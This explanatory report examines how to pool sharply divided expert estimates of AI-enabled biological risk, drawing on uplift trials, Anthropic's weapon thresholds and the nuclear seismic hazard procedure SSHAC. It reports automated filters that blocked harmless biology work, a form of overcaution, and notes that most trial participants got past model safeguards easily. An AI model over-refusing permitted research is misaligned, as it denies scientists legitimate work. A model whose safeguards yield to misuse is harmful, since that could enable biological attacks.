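# Combining sharply divided expert opinion on AI-enabled biological risk

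## The dispute over AI and biological risk, and how estimates are pooled

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer advanced questions in biology and help plan research. Students, doctors and scientists use them for this every day, but the same help could enable someone to start an epidemic, deliberately or through carelessness. Biologists, biosecurity specialists, AI researchers and professional forecasters disagree about how much the models add to this risk, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

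The disagreement matters because companies releasing new models and governments regulating them must decide whether a model adds enough biological risk to need restrictions. Estimates for most hazards start with a count of past cases, as when an insurer counts house fires. But there is no public record of anyone using a language model to carry out a biological attack, only suspicions of misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on misuse in 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company described five cases of dual-use biological research with Claude (work that can serve both harmless and harmful ends) and banned accounts. Five cases that one company noticed among its own users show that the worry has some basis, but they can't be used to estimate how often such research would end in an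 epidemic.

Restrictions also have drawbacks, which are easier to see. Anthropic's publicly available Claude Fable 5 came with automatic filters that blocked much harmless biology work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce these false alarms. Dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits, so the restrictions still hindered virologists with peaceful projects.

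### Uplift, test scores and epidemics

The central term in the dispute is uplift, the increase in what a person can do, or in the risk, from having AI compared with having only other tools such as the internet. If a chatbot gives a student information that a search engine would have turned up in five minutes, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the answer looks. In an early study, Soice and colleagues (2023) had small groups of students with no scientific training question chatbots about dangerous pathogens, and concluded that the models would make such agents widely accessible. But no group used the internet alone, as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, so the study could not show what the chatbots had added.

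People on both sides also tend to conflate a model's score on a biology test, a person's success at a task with the model's help, and the yearly chance of an epidemic. A large change in one can accompany a small change in another.

Models' test scores are the easiest evidence to obtain, and they are high. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of hard questions about practical problems in virology, on which experts average about 22%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58%. But a person using a model does not necessarily score as well as the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to several models averaged 25% on a molecular biology test, while models working alone reached 49%.

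The yearly chance of an epidemic depends on things that tests of a model don't measure, such as how many people would try to cause one, whether they could manage the physical work, and how far an outbreak would spread before anyone contained it. A model's test score could double without changing the yearly chance if nobody with bad intentions needed that kind of help. A modest gain for each user could matter a great deal if many people were trying. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists for the yearly chance directly in 2025, but most research measures test scores or people's success at tasks and draws conclusions about risk from those results. The people who build the tests know about this gap. In *SecureBio AI*, a review of the year at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe an effort to go beyond testing a model's knowledge of biology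 and find out whether it expands what people could do to cause harm.

### The case for concern

People who think that current models already raise the risk rely on test scores and, increasingly, on trials with human participants. Brent and McKelvey (2025) make a strong version of this case in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they count on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that the skill barrier does not always hold, but it is weak evidence of how often it holds, because people who try such things and fail leave few traces, and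 explosives chemistry differs in many ways from work with living organisms.

A measured effect comes from the trial by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and set them eight groups of computer-based tasks. Ten came from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science, and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each alternated between using only the internet and using a choice of leading language models from the first half of 2025, so that differences in ability would largely cancel out. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer design and coding tasks, usually one each, either with the models or without them. Participants had up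 to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

The novices with models did much better than those with only the internet, with accuracies of a little over 17% and about 5% after statistical adjustment. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as "4.16 times more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5, which is still a large effect. Novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 5% for those without, and 41% against 10% on a related test about human pathogens. Experts working without AI had taken four of the eight tests, and the novices with models beat them on three of those four.

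The results on the question-and-answer tests come from only ten people, though each answered many questions, and some participants had worked with language models before. The comparison with experts is also inexact, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models gave no advantage on one group of tasks, a long virology design exercise in which novices with only the internet scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave every participant the key published paper, so nobody had to search the literature for it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If providing the paper explains the result, much of the uplift in this kind of work comes from finding the right source, and someone with a knowledgeable colleague would gain less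 from a model than the headline figure.

Other features of the trial point towards a larger effect. Models working alone often outscored the people using them, so more skilful users would presumably have gained more, and developers have since released considerably stronger models. Safeguards made little difference, as 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. The results on confidence complicate both sides' arguments. Participants with models who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for participants without models, but anyone who acted on such answers in a laboratory would still be wrong more often than right.

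### The case for doubt

The review by Peppin and colleagues is the fullest early statement of the sceptical position. Several of its thirteen authors worked for companies that build language models, including Cohere and Mistral AI, and others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They reviewed the public evidence available in late 2024 and concluded that it did not support the popular alarm.

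Peppin and colleagues argued in part that information helps mostly with the early stages of the chain from a person's intention to an epidemic, while the later stages require materials, equipment and specialist training. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They also argued that the chain has to begin with someone who means harm or is reckless, and that a language model does not obviously create more such people. They knew of no empirical study linking access to information through a model to any later stage. They therefore recommended that researchers examine the whole chain and stop treating a model's knowledge of biology as a measure of danger.

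The rest of the argument concerns method. Peppin and colleagues found four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. The study by Soice and colleagues made no comparison with the internet. A RAND team randomly assigned 45 people of varying expertise to groups that used either the internet alone or the internet and a model, and the two sets of groups produced plans that scored about equally well. OpenAI studied 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not fully report the method or the statistical significance. The same outside contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies that made a comparison with the internet.

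Peppin and colleagues rightly complain of small samples in these studies. But a small sample also makes it easy to miss a real effect of moderate size, so a finding of no significant uplift among 45 people offers limited reassurance. Their conclusion that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk was stronger than studies of this quality could support. Their claim that nobody yet knew was better supported, and they acknowledged that more capable models might change their conclusion.

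Two years later, the claim about information looks weaker. The trial by Zhang and colleagues included the comparison with the internet that Soice and colleagues lacked, and found a large and statistically clear gain on most of its tasks. The claim about laboratory skill has held up better so far. In February 2026, a randomised trial with novices in a real laboratory reported no significant overall benefit from AI help on its core tasks. Both trials used models from 2025, and neither could measure how many people want to do harm.

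The two sides disagree about less than they did. A careful sceptic can now grant that models help novices with biology tasks done at a computer, and Zhang and colleagues call the step from digital tasks to the laboratory an urgent open question. Whether the help carries over to the laboratory is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a participant's view on the main dispute. If later trials showed that it carried over fully, sceptics would lose much of their case. If repeated trials with stronger models showed no such effect, people who now worry about novices would have to shift their concern, perhaps to trained scientists. Either way, the number of people with harmful intentions would remain uncertain, and no trial is likely to settle it.

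### How companies decide

Companies have to act before the main disputed questions are resolved, and for now they rely on their own judgement. Anthropic, which publishes its reasoning in some detail, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with added protections against use in weapons development. It later explained this as a precaution, because test results had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. That is a lower standard than proof of uplift, and a sensible one when underestimating the risk could do far more harm than overestimating it.

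The company's policy now contains two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 (CB stands for chemical and biological). A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is currently the main barrier to new kinds of weapon. Both definitions describe what people could do with a model and don't include the probability that anyone will do it.

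On 1 September 2026 Anthropic applied these thresholds to one new model, which it released to everyone as Claude Fable 5.1, with strong safeguards, and to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser ones. Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, and treated this one as having passed. It judged, again with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2. It described the risk that remained from known weapons with the safeguards in place as "low, but still not negligible".

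Much of the evidence behind the CB-2 decision came from small groups of experts, who worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and then rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert). The median rating among the biologists was 2. Among the chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and a third gave it 0. Those three chemists were a very small divided panel, meaning a group of experts whose estimates fall into separate clusters rather than around one centre. If the two higher ratings count as 3s, the chemists' average is 2, a rating none of them gave.

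Anthropic also ran an exercise on a beneficial problem, in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had the experts, and one team without a plant specialist beat a team with one on every measure. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Because all the teams had the model, the only evidence of how much it helped is the participants' opinion. Seven of the nine thought the task would have been impossible without it.

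This result appears close to the definition of CB-2. Anthropic weighed it against the model's weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that took real expertise to notice. Red-team participants who knew the subject tended to catch those mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. The conclusion that Mythos 5.1 fell below CB-2 may well be right, but it required weighing unlike things against each other, and other people could have weighed them differently. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its next model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

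In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presented one model with two levels of safeguards, and invited biomedical research organisations to apply for the less restricted version. The company again decided that the model did not reach CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without the model. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

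Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but disliked how Anthropic had reached it. In Mowshowitz's view, the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition, and outsiders never learn what higher number would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Mowshowitz's earlier commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the laboratory would change the threshold or find some other way to disregard it. It also predicted that laboratories would act on an obviously risky model even if it stayed below the threshold, so the criticism is of the thresholds more than of the people who apply them. A regulator would need a firmer estimate, because a risk described as "low, but still not negligible" is hard to weigh against the downsides of restricting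 a model.

### Turning many estimates into one

Elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts and recording their reasons. The organiser first defines the event precisely enough that everyone could agree afterwards whether it had happened. "An AI-enabled biological disaster" is too vague, while "an epidemic of human origin that kills more than a stated number of people in a given calendar year" comes closer. Each expert then answers alone, giving a probability for an event or, for an uncertain quantity such as a number of deaths, usually a range that the expert is 90% sure contains the true value. In many procedures the experts then see one another's answers, discuss them and revise their own. Whoever commissioned the work generally wants the final answers combined into a single number.

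A pooling rule is a formula that combines several estimates into one, and three are in common use. The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of experts. The median is the middle estimate when they are ordered from lowest to highest. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* estimates, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. Forecasters like the geometric mean for small probabilities because the difference between 0.01% and 0.1% then counts as much as the difference between 0.1% and 1%.

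When experts roughly agree, the choice of pooling rule hardly matters. If six experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.1% and five put it at 0.2%, the mean is 0.15%, the median 0.10% and the geometric mean 0.14%. The difference would change few decisions.

In an invented panel with a split like the one in this dispute, six experts say 0.01% and five say 2%. The mean is (6 × 0.01 + 5 × 2) / 11, or 0.91%. The median is the sixth-lowest estimate, 0.01%. The geometric mean is the eleventh root of 0.01⁶ × 2⁵, or 0.11%. The highest of these results is about ninety times the lowest. The table also shows how the results change if one expert switches sides or one camp becomes more extreme.

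| The eleven estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six say 0.01%, five say 2% | 0.91% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| One expert changes sides: five say 0.01%, six say 2% | 1.10% | 2% | 0.18% |
| The lower camp goes lower: six say 0.0001%, five say 2% | 0.91% | 0.0001% | 0.009% |
| The upper camp goes higher: six say 0.01%, five say 20% | 9.1% | 0.01% | 0.32% |

A government might promise to restrict a model whenever the panel's figure exceeds 0.5%. The original panel's mean would trigger the restriction, but its median and geometric mean would not. If one expert changed their mind, the median would rise by a factor of 200 and trigger it too, even if the evidence about the model had not changed.

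Mathematics can show what each pooling rule preserves, but not which rule is correct. The mean preserves expected harm. If the decision-maker thinks each of the eleven experts is equally likely to be right, the probability of an epidemic is 0.91%, and multiplying it by the damage from an epidemic gives the average of the damages the experts would each expect. Under the mean, the pooled probabilities of a deliberate epidemic and an accidental one also sum to the pooled probability of either, as long as the two cannot both occur. However, the upper camp determines the mean almost alone. When the six sceptics in the table lower their estimate a hundredfold, the mean does not visibly change.

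The median reflects the majority's position and is little affected by extreme answers, which makes it attractive when some participants may be careless or partisan. On a panel split into two camps, however, few or no estimates lie in the middle, so the median reflects one camp's view and leaves out the other's. If the camps are nearly equal in size, a single person's answer can determine which view it reflects.

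The geometric mean preserves ratios. If every expert doubles their estimate, the mean doubles. If one expert out of eleven raises or lowers their estimate by a factor of 200, the mean moves in the same direction by the eleventh root of 200, or about 1.6. This suits people who think of their disagreement in factors of ten. Its weakness is that very small estimates can lower the result sharply, and a single estimate of exactly zero makes the result zero, whatever the other ten experts think.

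The pooled estimate can depend even on how the question is asked. A yearly chance of 0.01% is equivalent to one epidemic every 10,000 years on average, and 2% to one every 50 years. The mean of the eleven experts' probabilities was 0.91%, or one epidemic in about 109 years. Had the organiser asked them for the average wait instead, the mean would have been about 5,480 years, or a yearly chance of 0.018%, even though their beliefs were the same. The geometric mean is about 900 years and the median 10,000 whichever question is asked, so at least these two rules do not depend on the choice of units.

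Choosing a rule therefore means judging which errors matter and whose view should prevail, and a person who chooses after seeing the estimates can largely choose the answer. Choosing the rule in advance prevents this but does not make the rule neutral. The result also depends on who sits on the panel. The six-to-five split in the example reflects whom the organiser invited, and inviting two more people from the upper camp would have changed the median from 0.01% to 2%. An organiser can avoid some of this by reporting both clusters, with their sizes and reasons, without pooling them. This represents the panel's views more honestly, but the government with the 0.5% rule would still have to decide what to do.

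### What makes an estimate defensible

If no formula can be shown to be correct, people who rely on a pooled estimate need another way to defend it to those who dislike it. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, offered an influential one in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). He argued that any scientific use of expert judgement should be open to scrutiny, testable against data, neutral in its incentives, and fair to the experts at the outset. An estimate is defensible if the procedure that produced it meets these four conditions. It may still turn out to be wrong, but critics can then say where the procedure failed.

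A method is open to scrutiny if a competent outsider can see the questions, the individual answers and the calculation, and can reproduce the result. Anthropic's threshold decisions partly meet this standard. The company publishes its rating scales and many of the ratings, but its staff use their own judgement to get from the ratings to a verdict, and nobody else can reproduce that step.

Testability is the hardest condition to meet here, because one cannot check a yearly probability this small by waiting. If the true figure were 2%, the chance of a decade without an epidemic would still be about 82%, and if it were 0.01%, about 99.9%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore shift the odds between the two camps by a factor of only 1.2. Cooke's method instead tests the experts on seed questions, which come from their own field and have true answers that the organiser knows or soon will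 know. The organiser checks how well each expert's stated ranges match those answers. Skill on the seed questions may not carry over to the question of real interest, but a panel without seed questions has no evidence to counter the suspicion that its members are guessing.

Incentives are neutral when experts do best by stating what they believe. Pooling rules differ in how much an expert can gain by exaggerating. If one member of the upper camp in the eleven-expert example wants restrictions badly enough to write 50% instead of 2%, the mean rises from 0.91% to 5.3%. A sceptic who wants to prevent restrictions can cut the geometric mean from 0.11% to 0.05% by writing one in a hundred million instead of one in ten thousand. Neither can shift the median by exaggerating. Organisers need neutral incentives too, and a company that judges its own product has an obvious interest in the verdict,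 even if its staff are scrupulous.

Fairness requires the organiser to treat the experts as equals until there is evidence about their accuracy. The organiser may then weight them differently. Cooke himself favoured performance weighting, which gives experts weights based on how well they answered questions with known answers. But fairness rules out deciding, before any such test, that one profession's views count for less. Both camps in this dispute could be tempted to do that. A laboratory virologist may discount AI researchers because they have never grown cell cultures, and an AI researcher may discount the virologist for not having tried a chatbot in two years.

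## Earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tried to estimate how often earthquakes would shake power plants in the eastern United States. A large earthquake had struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American plants, that another could occur there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Such earthquakes were too rare in the region to estimate their frequency by counting them, and geologists did not understand what caused them, so two organisations turned to experts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory, studied 69 plant sites for the Commission. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, studied 56 of the same sites.

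Both teams used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a chosen level. One input describes where earthquakes start, how large they can be and how often they happen. Another describes how strongly the ground moves at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. The analyst multiplies each possible earthquake's yearly rate by the chance that it would shake the site harder than the chosen level, then adds up the results. Because experts disagree about the inputs, the analyst repeats the calculation with many combinations of their answers, which produces a distribution of estimates for each site, with a mean and a median.

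### Two studies of the same sites

Livermore and EPRI questioned their experts differently, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). Livermore sent written questionnaires to one panel on earthquake sources and another on ground motion. The experts asked for whatever data they thought they needed and had little contact with one another. EPRI put its source experts into teams that each included a geologist, a seismologist and a geophysicist, gave every team the same database, and held workshops on rival hypotheses. It had no panel on ground motion, so its own analysts chose and weighted three models.

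The final reports of 1989 ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher. The medians differed much less than the means. The National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, later reviewed the episode and described the gap between the means as orders of magnitude.

When numbers span several powers of ten, their mean depends mostly on the largest, as the invented panels in the previous section showed. Livermore's distributions were also much wider than EPRI's. The Department of Energy, which had to set design rules for its own nuclear sites, published *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), a standard on how to use the two studies. An appendix, *Some Observed Differences and Consistencies* (1992), compares the spreads. For moderate shaking, EPRI's 85th percentile was about 3 to 4.5 times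 its median, while Livermore's was 7 to 9 times.

Suppose both studies had given a site a median of 1 in 100,000 per year, and the logarithms of the estimates followed a bell curve. The mean would then exceed the median by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. If the 85th percentile is 3.5 times the median, σ is about 1.2 and the mean is about 2 in 100,000. If it is 8 times the median, σ is about 2.0 and the mean is about 7.5 in 100,000. Livermore's experts could therefore have agreed with EPRI's about the median and only been less certain, and their mean would still have been more than three times as high. It is reasonable for the mean to rise with uncertainty, since a plant owner who knows less has more reason to fear the upper end. But the mean then depends heavily on how well experts judge their own uncertainty, and they often judge it poorly.

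### The fifth expert

Those Livermore ratios exclude one of the laboratory's five ground-motion experts, known as Expert 5, whose estimates were well outside the range of the other four. Livermore's results circulated in two versions, labelled 4GX and 5GX for four and five ground-motion experts, so readers could see how much Expert 5 had added.

One expert can greatly raise the average. If four experts put a yearly probability at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 21 in 100,000, and 96% of it comes from the fifth. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues point out in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) that equal weighting can produce an answer in such cases that nobody, including the outlier, thinks is representative of the field.

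The Department of Energy's drafts differed on whether to include Expert 5. One version brought the expert back in, and a reviewer objected in the standard's *Part A Comments* (1992) that this raised the peak acceleration used for evaluating facilities by about 25–40%. The published *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) recommended the median curves from both studies, without Expert 5. The reviewer could cite numerous studies in favour of the exclusion, but dropping an expert after seeing the results invites the suspicion that the answer was unwelcome, and neither study had rules for this situation.

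### How the questions shaped the answers

Livermore's researchers first looked for technical causes of the gap, and in 1987 they named three. The teams had used different minimum earthquake sizes and different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil. The National Research Council accepted that these differences explained how the calculations diverged, but the differences did not explain why competent people with much the same knowledge had supplied such different inputs.

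Further work at Livermore traced the difference to how the teams had obtained the experts' answers. One fault involved the standard formula for how often earthquakes occur, log₁₀ N = a − bM, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or greater. The value of *a* sets the overall level, and *b* sets how quickly larger earthquakes become rarer. The source experts' answers did not link the two values, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists this among the important causes of the difference.

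Treating *a* and *b* as independent can produce earthquake rates that contradict the record. Suppose a region's record contains one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years. Values of *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 fit that record and imply a magnitude 7 earthquake every 10,000 years. The record fits equally well with *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 1.125, or with *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 0.875, which imply one every 24,000 and every 4,200 years respectively. A computer that treats the two ranges as independent will also combine *a* = 3.5 with *b* = 0.875, which implies a magnitude 7 earthquake every 420 years and ten times as many magnitude 4 earthquakes as the record contains. An expert would presumably reject this result if shown it, but Livermore had given its experts only limited feedback on what their answers implied.

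In the early 1990s Livermore questioned experts again, and the source experts revised their answers. The ground-motion experts had earlier put weights on published models, but this time they were interviewed individually and estimated the shaking directly for a set of magnitudes and distances. The difference between the two studies' means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors, which the National Research Council considered satisfactory given all the other uncertainties.

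Livermore's means were still systematically higher for yearly probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes usually contributes most to the risk at a nuclear plant. Budnitz and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation for the original differences. But the numbers changed so much when Livermore changed its questions that the questioning must have caused much of the original gap. The new agreement shows that two teams could get similar answers, not that the answers were right.

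### The committee's procedure

In 1993 the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz. Some sponsors wanted it to reconcile the two studies, but the members decided that developing a better procedure for future studies would be more useful.

The procedure that Budnitz and colleagues published in 1997 aims for an estimate that represents the views the technical community would hold if all its members had seen the same data and heard the same arguments. A panel serves as a sample of that community. Someone must also take intellectual responsibility for the result and defend it, because responsibility in earlier studies was so diffuse that nobody clearly owned the final numbers.

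Experts take three roles at different points. A proponent argues for a particular model or hypothesis, as scientists ordinarily do. An evaluator questions the proponents and judges how credible each hypothesis is, including those the evaluator dislikes. An integrator estimates how the whole informed community would distribute its belief. In a full study, proponents present their models, and the panel members act first as evaluators and then as integrators. A panel member may speak as a proponent to explain a model but must then give up that role, and the committee recommended setting rules in advance for removing people who could not. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, an expert who promoted one theory to the exclusion of all others could lose their place on the panel.

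How much work a question deserves depends on how contentious it is and how much it affects the hazard. The committee defined four levels of study and illustrated the first three with a bridge in southeastern Illinois:

- **Level 1:** A technical integrator, who may be one person or a team, reads the published studies and estimates the community's range of views.
- **Level 2:** The integrator also contacts researchers with local knowledge. If a geologist believes that large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years, the integrator asks how certain the dates are and what other people think of them.
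- **Level 3:** The integrator brings the rival proponents together in workshops and has them debate the points that matter most to the hazard.
- **Level 4:** A panel of evaluators makes its own estimates. A technical facilitator/integrator, typically a team of two or three, runs the discussions and combines the results.

At Level 4 the panel first settles the exact wording of the questions, receives a common set of data and practises expressing beliefs as probabilities. The panel discusses the data and each model's logic before discussing numbers. The facilitator encourages "active listening", in which listeners show they have understood an argument by explaining it back to the person who made it, whether or not they agree. Each expert then gives estimates in an individual interview, sees the other experts' estimates and the hazard they imply, and may revise. Finally, each expert estimates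 what the wider community would say after the same process, and the facilitator combines these estimates and records the reasons.

Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus a panel might reach: on a single model or value, on a single probability distribution, on a distribution that represents the panel, or on a distribution that represents the whole community. They seek only the last, since people who disagree about the science may still agree on how widely opinion is spread. The committee's trial workshops on ground motion gave some support to this. The experts differed over which model they would use if they could use only one, but when they spread weights over all the models, their weights were very similar. Discussion had also shown that several disagreements were misunderstandings.

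Peer reviewers usually see a study only after it is finished. The committee recommended participatory peer review, in which reviewers follow the study from the start and can ask for changes while it is under way. The committee acknowledged that reviewers who help steer a study lose some of their independence from it.

### When one expert counts for less

The committee preferred equal weighting because it spares the facilitator from naming the best expert. Equal weighting is appropriate only if the experts are equally credible, depend on shared data and models to a similar degree, and together form an unbiased sample of their community. The workshops are meant to create these conditions. If an expert's view would be much rarer in the full community than it is on the panel, the facilitator may use unequal weights.

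Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. In one earlier study, an expert was certain of earthquakes of the highest intensity on a twelve-step scale throughout a region of the country. On a panel of five, that expert represents a fifth of opinion. But if only one in a hundred specialists would hold that view, the facilitator can justify giving the expert a weight of 1/100. In the invented panel with four estimates of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 1,000, giving the highest estimate that weight cuts the mean from 21 in 100,000 to about 2 in 100,000.

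With this argument, nobody has to rule on who is right, but it favors popular views, and a lone expert may be alone because the others have overlooked something. The requirement that an outlier lack good support offers some protection, but the people who judge that support are the facilitator and the rest of the panel, who by definition disagree with the outlier.

Unequal weights are also likely to lower the estimated hazard. The committee advised facilitators not to bother reducing an expert's weight when the final answer would hardly change, and an unusually low estimate hardly changes a mean. Facilitators will therefore mostly reduce the weights of experts who gave high estimates. This saves effort and arguments in a single study, but repeating it across many studies would tend to lower the estimated risk.

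In rare cases the facilitator may abandon numerical weights. In the committee's example, two experts' probability curves differ because one trusts a piece of evidence and the other considers it irrelevant. The facilitator studies their arguments, decides that the evidence probably doesn't apply at very low values but can't be dismissed at moderate ones, and draws a third curve. The experts comment on the new curve, the facilitator may adjust it, and the published record includes all the curves and arguments.

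### Discretion and cost

The National Research Council was impressed by the facilitator's role and by the trial workshops. It considered the committee's most important message to be that careful choice of experts and skilful discussion improve an estimate. It was less sure that experts can assess what their whole community thinks about every relevant issue. It also criticised the committee for not documenting in detail how it drew its lessons from earlier studies, and for recommending some statistics that were more sophisticated than the data justified. The Council expected the cost of a full study to limit the procedure almost entirely to major critical facilities.

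The facilitator's discretion is harder to assess. Budnitz and colleagues insist that the facilitator is not a "super-expert" with the final say on the science, yet a facilitator who draws a third curve between two experts' curves has decided a scientific question. The National Research Council did not consider this a serious drawback, and suggested that combining opinions by judgement may be at least as valid as using formulas. A formula still has an advantage by Cooke's standard that an outsider should be able to reproduce the result. Two facilitators could hear the same panel and draw different curves, and good records would only help critics see where they diverged. The procedure also does not test anyone on questions with known answers, the method that the next section describes. It relies on the experts' reputations and their behaviour in the workshops to justify assuming that they are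 equally credible.

### In regulation since 2012

American nuclear regulation relies on the procedure, though mostly in a cheaper form than the one the committee concentrated on. Guidelines issued in 2012 added practical detail, especially for Level 3, which the original document had barely distinguished from Levels 1 and 2. That year, after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the owners of all operating American plants to reassess their earthquake hazard. The owners used Level 3 studies, according to the commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). Engineers have also used the procedure in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. A plant owner who follows the procedure can expect a quicker review and a better chance of approval, but no guarantee.

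The 2018 guidelines require five things at every level: defined roles, an objective evaluation of all relevant data and models, a distribution that reflects the remaining uncertainty, enough documentation for others to reproduce the analysis, and independent participatory peer review. In 1997 the committee sought the range of views in the informed technical community, but the current guidelines call for the range of "technically defensible interpretations". Experts therefore no longer have to guess what absent colleagues think, which the National Research Council had doubted they could do. The change also weakens the case for giving an outlier a weight of 1/100, because a view that one specialist in a hundred holds may still be defensible.

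The guidelines include a test for whether a study is outdated. Analysts do a quick Level 1 study with the new evidence, compare its result with the existing estimate, and decide whether to keep, revise or replace the old study.

The procedure can't protect against uncertainty in steps where analysts don't use it. For years, they often handled the effect of local soil and rock separately. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues (2021), in *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2*, applied the procedure to this effect at two test sites. They found that some of the uncertainties in that step were at least as large as those about earthquake sources and ground motion.

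### What depends on shared data

Several parts of the procedure work because seismologists share a body of data. They can compare a proposed value of *a* or *b* with a catalogue of smaller earthquakes, and plot a ground-motion model against recordings. A panel that has studied the same catalogue and recordings comes close to meeting the committee's conditions for equal weighting. Because the data accumulate slowly, the committee could hope an estimate would stay useful for five to ten years.

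People who disagree about AI and biological risk have less shared evidence than earthquake experts do. They have no catalogue of small AI-enabled epidemics from which to extrapolate to large ones. A panel could jointly study the trials with novices, but those cover only the early steps towards an epidemic. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, and an organiser could not safely circulate every biological detail. New models can also make a trial's results out of date within months.

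The committee's treatment of outliers would also work badly for AI-enabled biological risk. A facilitator cannot say that one specialist in a hundred holds a view without knowing who the hundred are, and that depends on which virologists, AI researchers and forecasters count as informed. Each camp on a divided panel also has several members and can give reasons, so neither fits the committee's definition of an outlier.

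Other parts of the procedure don't need a catalogue. Experts on any subject can explain an opponent's argument back to that opponent, and a facilitator can show experts what their own answers imply. Suppose an expert on biological attacks gives one range for the number of people who will try and another for each person's chance of success. If the expert thinks a surge in attempts would come mostly from incompetent people, multiplying the upper ends of the two ranges gives a higher risk than the expert believes in. A facilitator could catch this mistake by asking the expert how the two ranges are related. Livermore made the same kind of mistake when it left *a* and *b* unlinked.

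## Air pollution deaths and the weighting of experts by accuracy

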